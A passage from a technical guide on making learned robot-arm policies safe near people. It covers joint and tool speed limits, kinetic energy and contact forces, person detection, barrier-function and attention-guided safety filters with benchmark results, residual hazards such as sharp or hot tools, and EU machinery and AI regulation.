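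Separate speed limits on each joint can also keep the tool slow, but they have to be very low. If every joint of a seven-joint arm could be 0.8 m from the tool, each would have to stay below 0.045 rad/s to guarantee a tool speed of at most 0.25 m/s. The wrist joints are closer than that, so the real limits can be somewhat higher. It is better for the safety controller to calculate the tool's speed from all the measured joint angles and speeds. Synapticon's product page *POSITRON SAFETY AI* claims that today's safety controllers do this for at most six axes, which would exclude a seven-joint arm. Synapticon sells an alternative, so designers should check this claim against the controller they plan to use.

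They should also check which functions a certificate covers. Synapticon lists SLP among the functions its safety drives and sensors provide, but not among the drive functions certified to SIL 3 and PL e.

Torque limits work best on joint 1, which turns about a vertical axis and doesn't carry the arm's weight. At joint 2, the limit must be high enough to hold the arm up in its most demanding posture. In an easier posture, holding the arm up takes less torque, and the rest of the allowed torque could press the arm against a person.

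### Adding information about people

If the speed limits never change, the arm has to move slowly even when nobody is near. With person detection, the safety controller can permit full speed in an empty cell, lower the limit when someone approaches and require a standstill when someone reaches in. A separate sensor detects the person, so detection doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

A light curtain detects that something has crossed a line, but not where it goes next. According to Synapticon, the laser scanners common on driverless vehicles detect only one plane just above the floor. Synapticon's system uses cameras to detect people in three dimensions and analyses the images in two different ways, for example with and without AI. It lifts a protective measure only if both analyses consistently find nobody. Certification to SIL 2 and PL d was still in progress. Because both analyses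 use the same cameras, both can fail in poor light.

Contact-force limits cover cases where detection comes too late. The arm compares measured joint torques with those expected for the motion, and stops or retreats if the difference is too large. This works without recognising a hand, but only after the arm has touched it, so the designer still has to keep the initial impact tolerable.

### Kinetic energy in the running example

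The energy of a moving arm is ½*mv*², where *m* is the effective mass, the mass the arm presents to an object its tool hits. Effective mass depends on the arm's posture and direction of motion. For an assumed 4 kg including the load, the energy is ½ × 4 × 0.25² = 0.125 J at 0.25 m/s and ½ × 4 × 2² = 8 J at 2 m/s, which is 64 times the energy at eight times the speed.

The 0.65 m/s peak in the drive-fault example gives 0.85 J, almost seven times the energy at the intended limit, so the designer has to include the reaction time.

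Whether someone gets hurt depends on the peak force as well as the energy. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness *k* and the hand cannot move away, the peak force is *v*√(*km*). The two stiffness values in this table are assumptions.

| | 0.25 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 0.125 J | 8 J |
| Peak force, hard contact (75,000 N/m) | 137 N | 1,095 N |
| Peak force, padded contact (10,000 N/m) | 50 N | 400 N |

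The same 0.125 J can therefore produce 50 N or 137 N. The tool's shape also matters, because 137 N spread over 1 cm² is a pressure of 1.4 N/mm², and the same force on a 1 mm² point produces a hundred times that pressure. A hand that is free to move absorbs less energy than one resting against the table. After the impact, the motors can keep pressing on a trapped hand, so a slow arm can still injure someone. For these reasons, ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, sets separate force and pressure limits for different parts of the body, with lower limits for clamping than for a brief impact.

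Designers should measure these forces on the real arm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks with safety scores, warns that its simulator calculates contact once per step and smooths out short peaks in force.

### Filters that change the setpoint

Some designers want the software to steer the robot around a person instead of only slowing it down. A scene-aware filter checks the policy's setpoint against a model of the surroundings and replaces it if it would lead to a collision. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes filters that change a dangerous command to the nearest safe one before it reaches the motors, and recommends a "decoupled architecture".

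Many of these filters use a control barrier function *h*, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. Here *h* can be the gap between gripper and hand, minus a margin. The filter requires that *h* shrink by no more than a fixed fraction *γ* in each step. With *γ* = 0.1 and *h* = 10 cm:

*h*_next ≥ (1 − *γ*)*h* = 0.9 × 10 cm = 9 cm

The gripper may therefore move at most 1 cm closer in this step, which is 0.2 m/s at 20 steps per second. At *h* = 5 cm the limit falls to 0.1 m/s. A gripper approaching at 0.3 m/s would start to slow when *h* reached 15 cm.

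The condition is only as reliable as the gap measurement. If the hand moves towards the gripper at 1 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 cm in one 50 ms step, even if the gripper stands still.

### An attention-guided filter

A filter that avoids every object would also keep the gripper from picking up its part. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the object the policy is reaching for by reading one attention head, a component of the policy's network that weights some parts of the image more than others. The object with the most attention relative to its size in the image counts as the target, and all the others count as obstacles. If no object clearly leads, the filter treats everything as an obstacle. A separate vision model tracks where the objects are.

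The filter was tested in simulation with π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, on four groups of tasks. In the hardest version, an obstacle moved for 1.5 s while the robot worked. The table shows the share of attempts with a collision.

| Task group | No filter | Obstacle located once, at the start | Attention-guided filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| Object | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
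| Goal | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% |
| Long | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% |

The filter cut the average collision rate from 76% to 27%. Task success rose in two groups and fell by 20 and 18 percentage points in the other two.

The second filter received the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator. When the obstacle didn't move, collisions still occurred in 4% to 36% of attempts, depending on the task group and the obstacle's position, so better perception alone would not remove all collisions. One reason is that both filters protect only the gripper, and Park and colleagues report collisions with the elbow and upper arm. They describe the barrier as a "practical safety margin" rather than a formal guarantee.

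For a cell with people, three details matter more than the averages:

- The software fits a shape to each object only at the start of an attempt, so a hand that reaches in later would have no shape to avoid. The tests used objects, not people.
- The filter removes the policy's target from the list of obstacles. If the policy mistook a hand for the part, the filter would stop protecting the hand.
- When the filter finds no safe command, its "emergency stop" is a command for zero movement. It comes from unrated software and does not remove power or monitor standstill.

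The filter also took an average of 49.3 ms per step on a workstation with two high-end GPUs, and the control period was 50 ms, so some steps would probably finish late. The motion controller therefore needs its timers even with a filter in place.

### A filter that takes instructions in words

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tried to make a filter that could enforce a user's new written rule, such as "avoid the milk box", without retraining.

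For each proposed action, a neural network estimates how close the robot would come to breaking the rule if it took that action and then did its best to avoid a violation. If that is too close, the filter chooses a different action. The estimate uses an idea from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and, like the switching rule in a simplex architecture, accounts for momentum.

The filter ran on 50 simulated scenes for each task. One version used camera images, and the other received exact object positions from the simulator.

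| Result | No filter | Camera images | Exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Grabbing a block: success | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 72% | 48% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 9% |

In the grabbing task, exact positions did not reduce collisions further, so the learned estimate of danger must have been at fault as well as perception. In the wiping task, the camera version prevented almost all useful work, and the arm still hit an obstacle in 72% of attempts.

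The filter also performed worse with objects that weren't in its training data. In a separate test with two objects per scene, the collision rate in the grabbing task rose from 26% with familiar objects to 52% with new ones. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow the rule.

They also asked 11 vision-language models to judge 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6% but also flagged 64% of the safe images. Two models called every image safe.

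### What a scene-aware filter is good for

These filters reduce collisions by using information that setpoint checks lack. The benchmarks deliberately put obstacles in the robot's way, so collision rates would be lower in ordinary work. Still, a filter that allows a collision in 14% of these attempts is far less reliable than a function that has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

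The guarantee for Römer and colleagues' filter holds only if the error in each person's position stays within a known limit. The two newer filters estimate the scene with learned models, and no one has established such a limit for those models. Both filters also use the internals of a vision-language-action policy, so they may miss the same hazards that the policy misses.

A scene-aware filter is still worth adding if it makes safety stops less frequent without preventing the robot from doing its work. Under the worst-setpoint rule, the designer treats the filter as part of the policy and assumes it too may output the worst permitted setpoint. The motion controller should therefore apply its value checks and rate limits to the filter's output.

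### Hazards that motion limits leave open

An arm can obey every limit on speed, position and force and still hurt someone. Synapticon gives the example of a robot cutting with a knife as a person approaches. The same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the robot is holding.

Recent benchmarks include many such hazards. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 13 categories, among them closeness to heat, steps in the wrong order and unsafe instructions. *HazardArena* (2026) includes sharp objects near a doll, electrical contact and ignition sources. One reason policies handle these situations badly, according to *SafeVLA-Bench*, is that training rewards the right action or end position but does not penalise excessive force, knocking over other objects or tilting a held one. On one set of tasks, the policies succeeded almost every time but still differed in safety.

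| Hazard | Why limiting motion is not enough | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp tool | A small force can cut | Guard that covers the edge except during cutting |
| Hot tool | A burn needs no impact | Insulated cover, or a barrier until the tool cools |
| Dropped load | The load falls freely | Gripper that holds without power, low carrying height |
| Tilted container | Liquid spills at low speed | Lid, or a limit on the measured wrist angle |
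| Wrong object handed over | The movement itself is correct | Dangerous objects kept out of reach, or a barcode check |
| Steps in the wrong order | Each movement is acceptable alone | Interlock, such as no power until a clamp closes |

A dropped load can carry more energy than a fast arm. A 2 kg part that falls 0.5 m lands with 9.8 J, while an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg moving at 2 m/s carries 8 J. A policy may also command the wrong grip because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

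Removing the hazard limits harm whatever the policy does. For its real-robot tests, *HazardArena* disconnected the power strip from the mains, used a soft mannequin as the baby and left the cigarette unlit. A supervisor also had an emergency stop within reach.

If a hazard can't be removed, software may be able to detect it. Synapticon's "Safe Behavioral AI" assesses the scene and tightens the safety limits when a task becomes risky. The company does not claim certification for this part. A designer can use such software to lower a speed limit, but should not let it raise the limit above what the safety-rated functions alone would allow.

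### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive. Some older documents give the original date of 14 January, which was later corrected (IBF Solutions).

The regulation requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within defined limits however their behaviour changes during operation, according to a law firm's summary, Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Annex III refers to the machine's defined task and movement space. The requirement is close to the worst-setpoint rule, since the maker has to show that the limits hold without predicting what the software will learn. A safety-rated position limit is direct evidence that the machine will stay within its movement space, but limits on the task are harder to enforce, as the hazards in the table above show.

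The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an independent body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, as well as machines with such systems built in. The policy in the running example should not trigger this requirement because it only moves the arm, but a person detector that kept learning after installation would. It is less clear whether the rules on self-evolving behaviour cover a network whose weights stay fixed between updates, and a maker should settle this before the conformity assessment.

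A second law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changes how AI rules apply to machines. Under its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only for automation has no safety function. This supports treating the policy differently from a person detector.

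The Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) says high-risk AI includes AI whose failure could endanger health and safety, provided the machine is of a type that the Machinery Regulation lists for third-party assessment. A policy that swings an arm at 2 m/s could meet the first condition. If safety-rated functions keep the worst permitted setpoint tolerable, the maker could argue that the policy's failure would not endanger anyone, although no authority has yet confirmed that reading.

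Under the Omnibus, the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will come through the Machinery Regulation instead of applying directly from the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for adding them. Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that until 2028 machinery will lack binding rules on matters such as training data. According to EUROGIP, however, the general health and safety requirements still apply in full, and makers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime.

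By contrast, manufacturers used the *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* to ask the European Commission to delay third-party assessment of self-evolving systems by at least 24 months. A maker who plans to sell such a system in 2027 should check the current text of the regulation to see when the assessment requirement takes effect.
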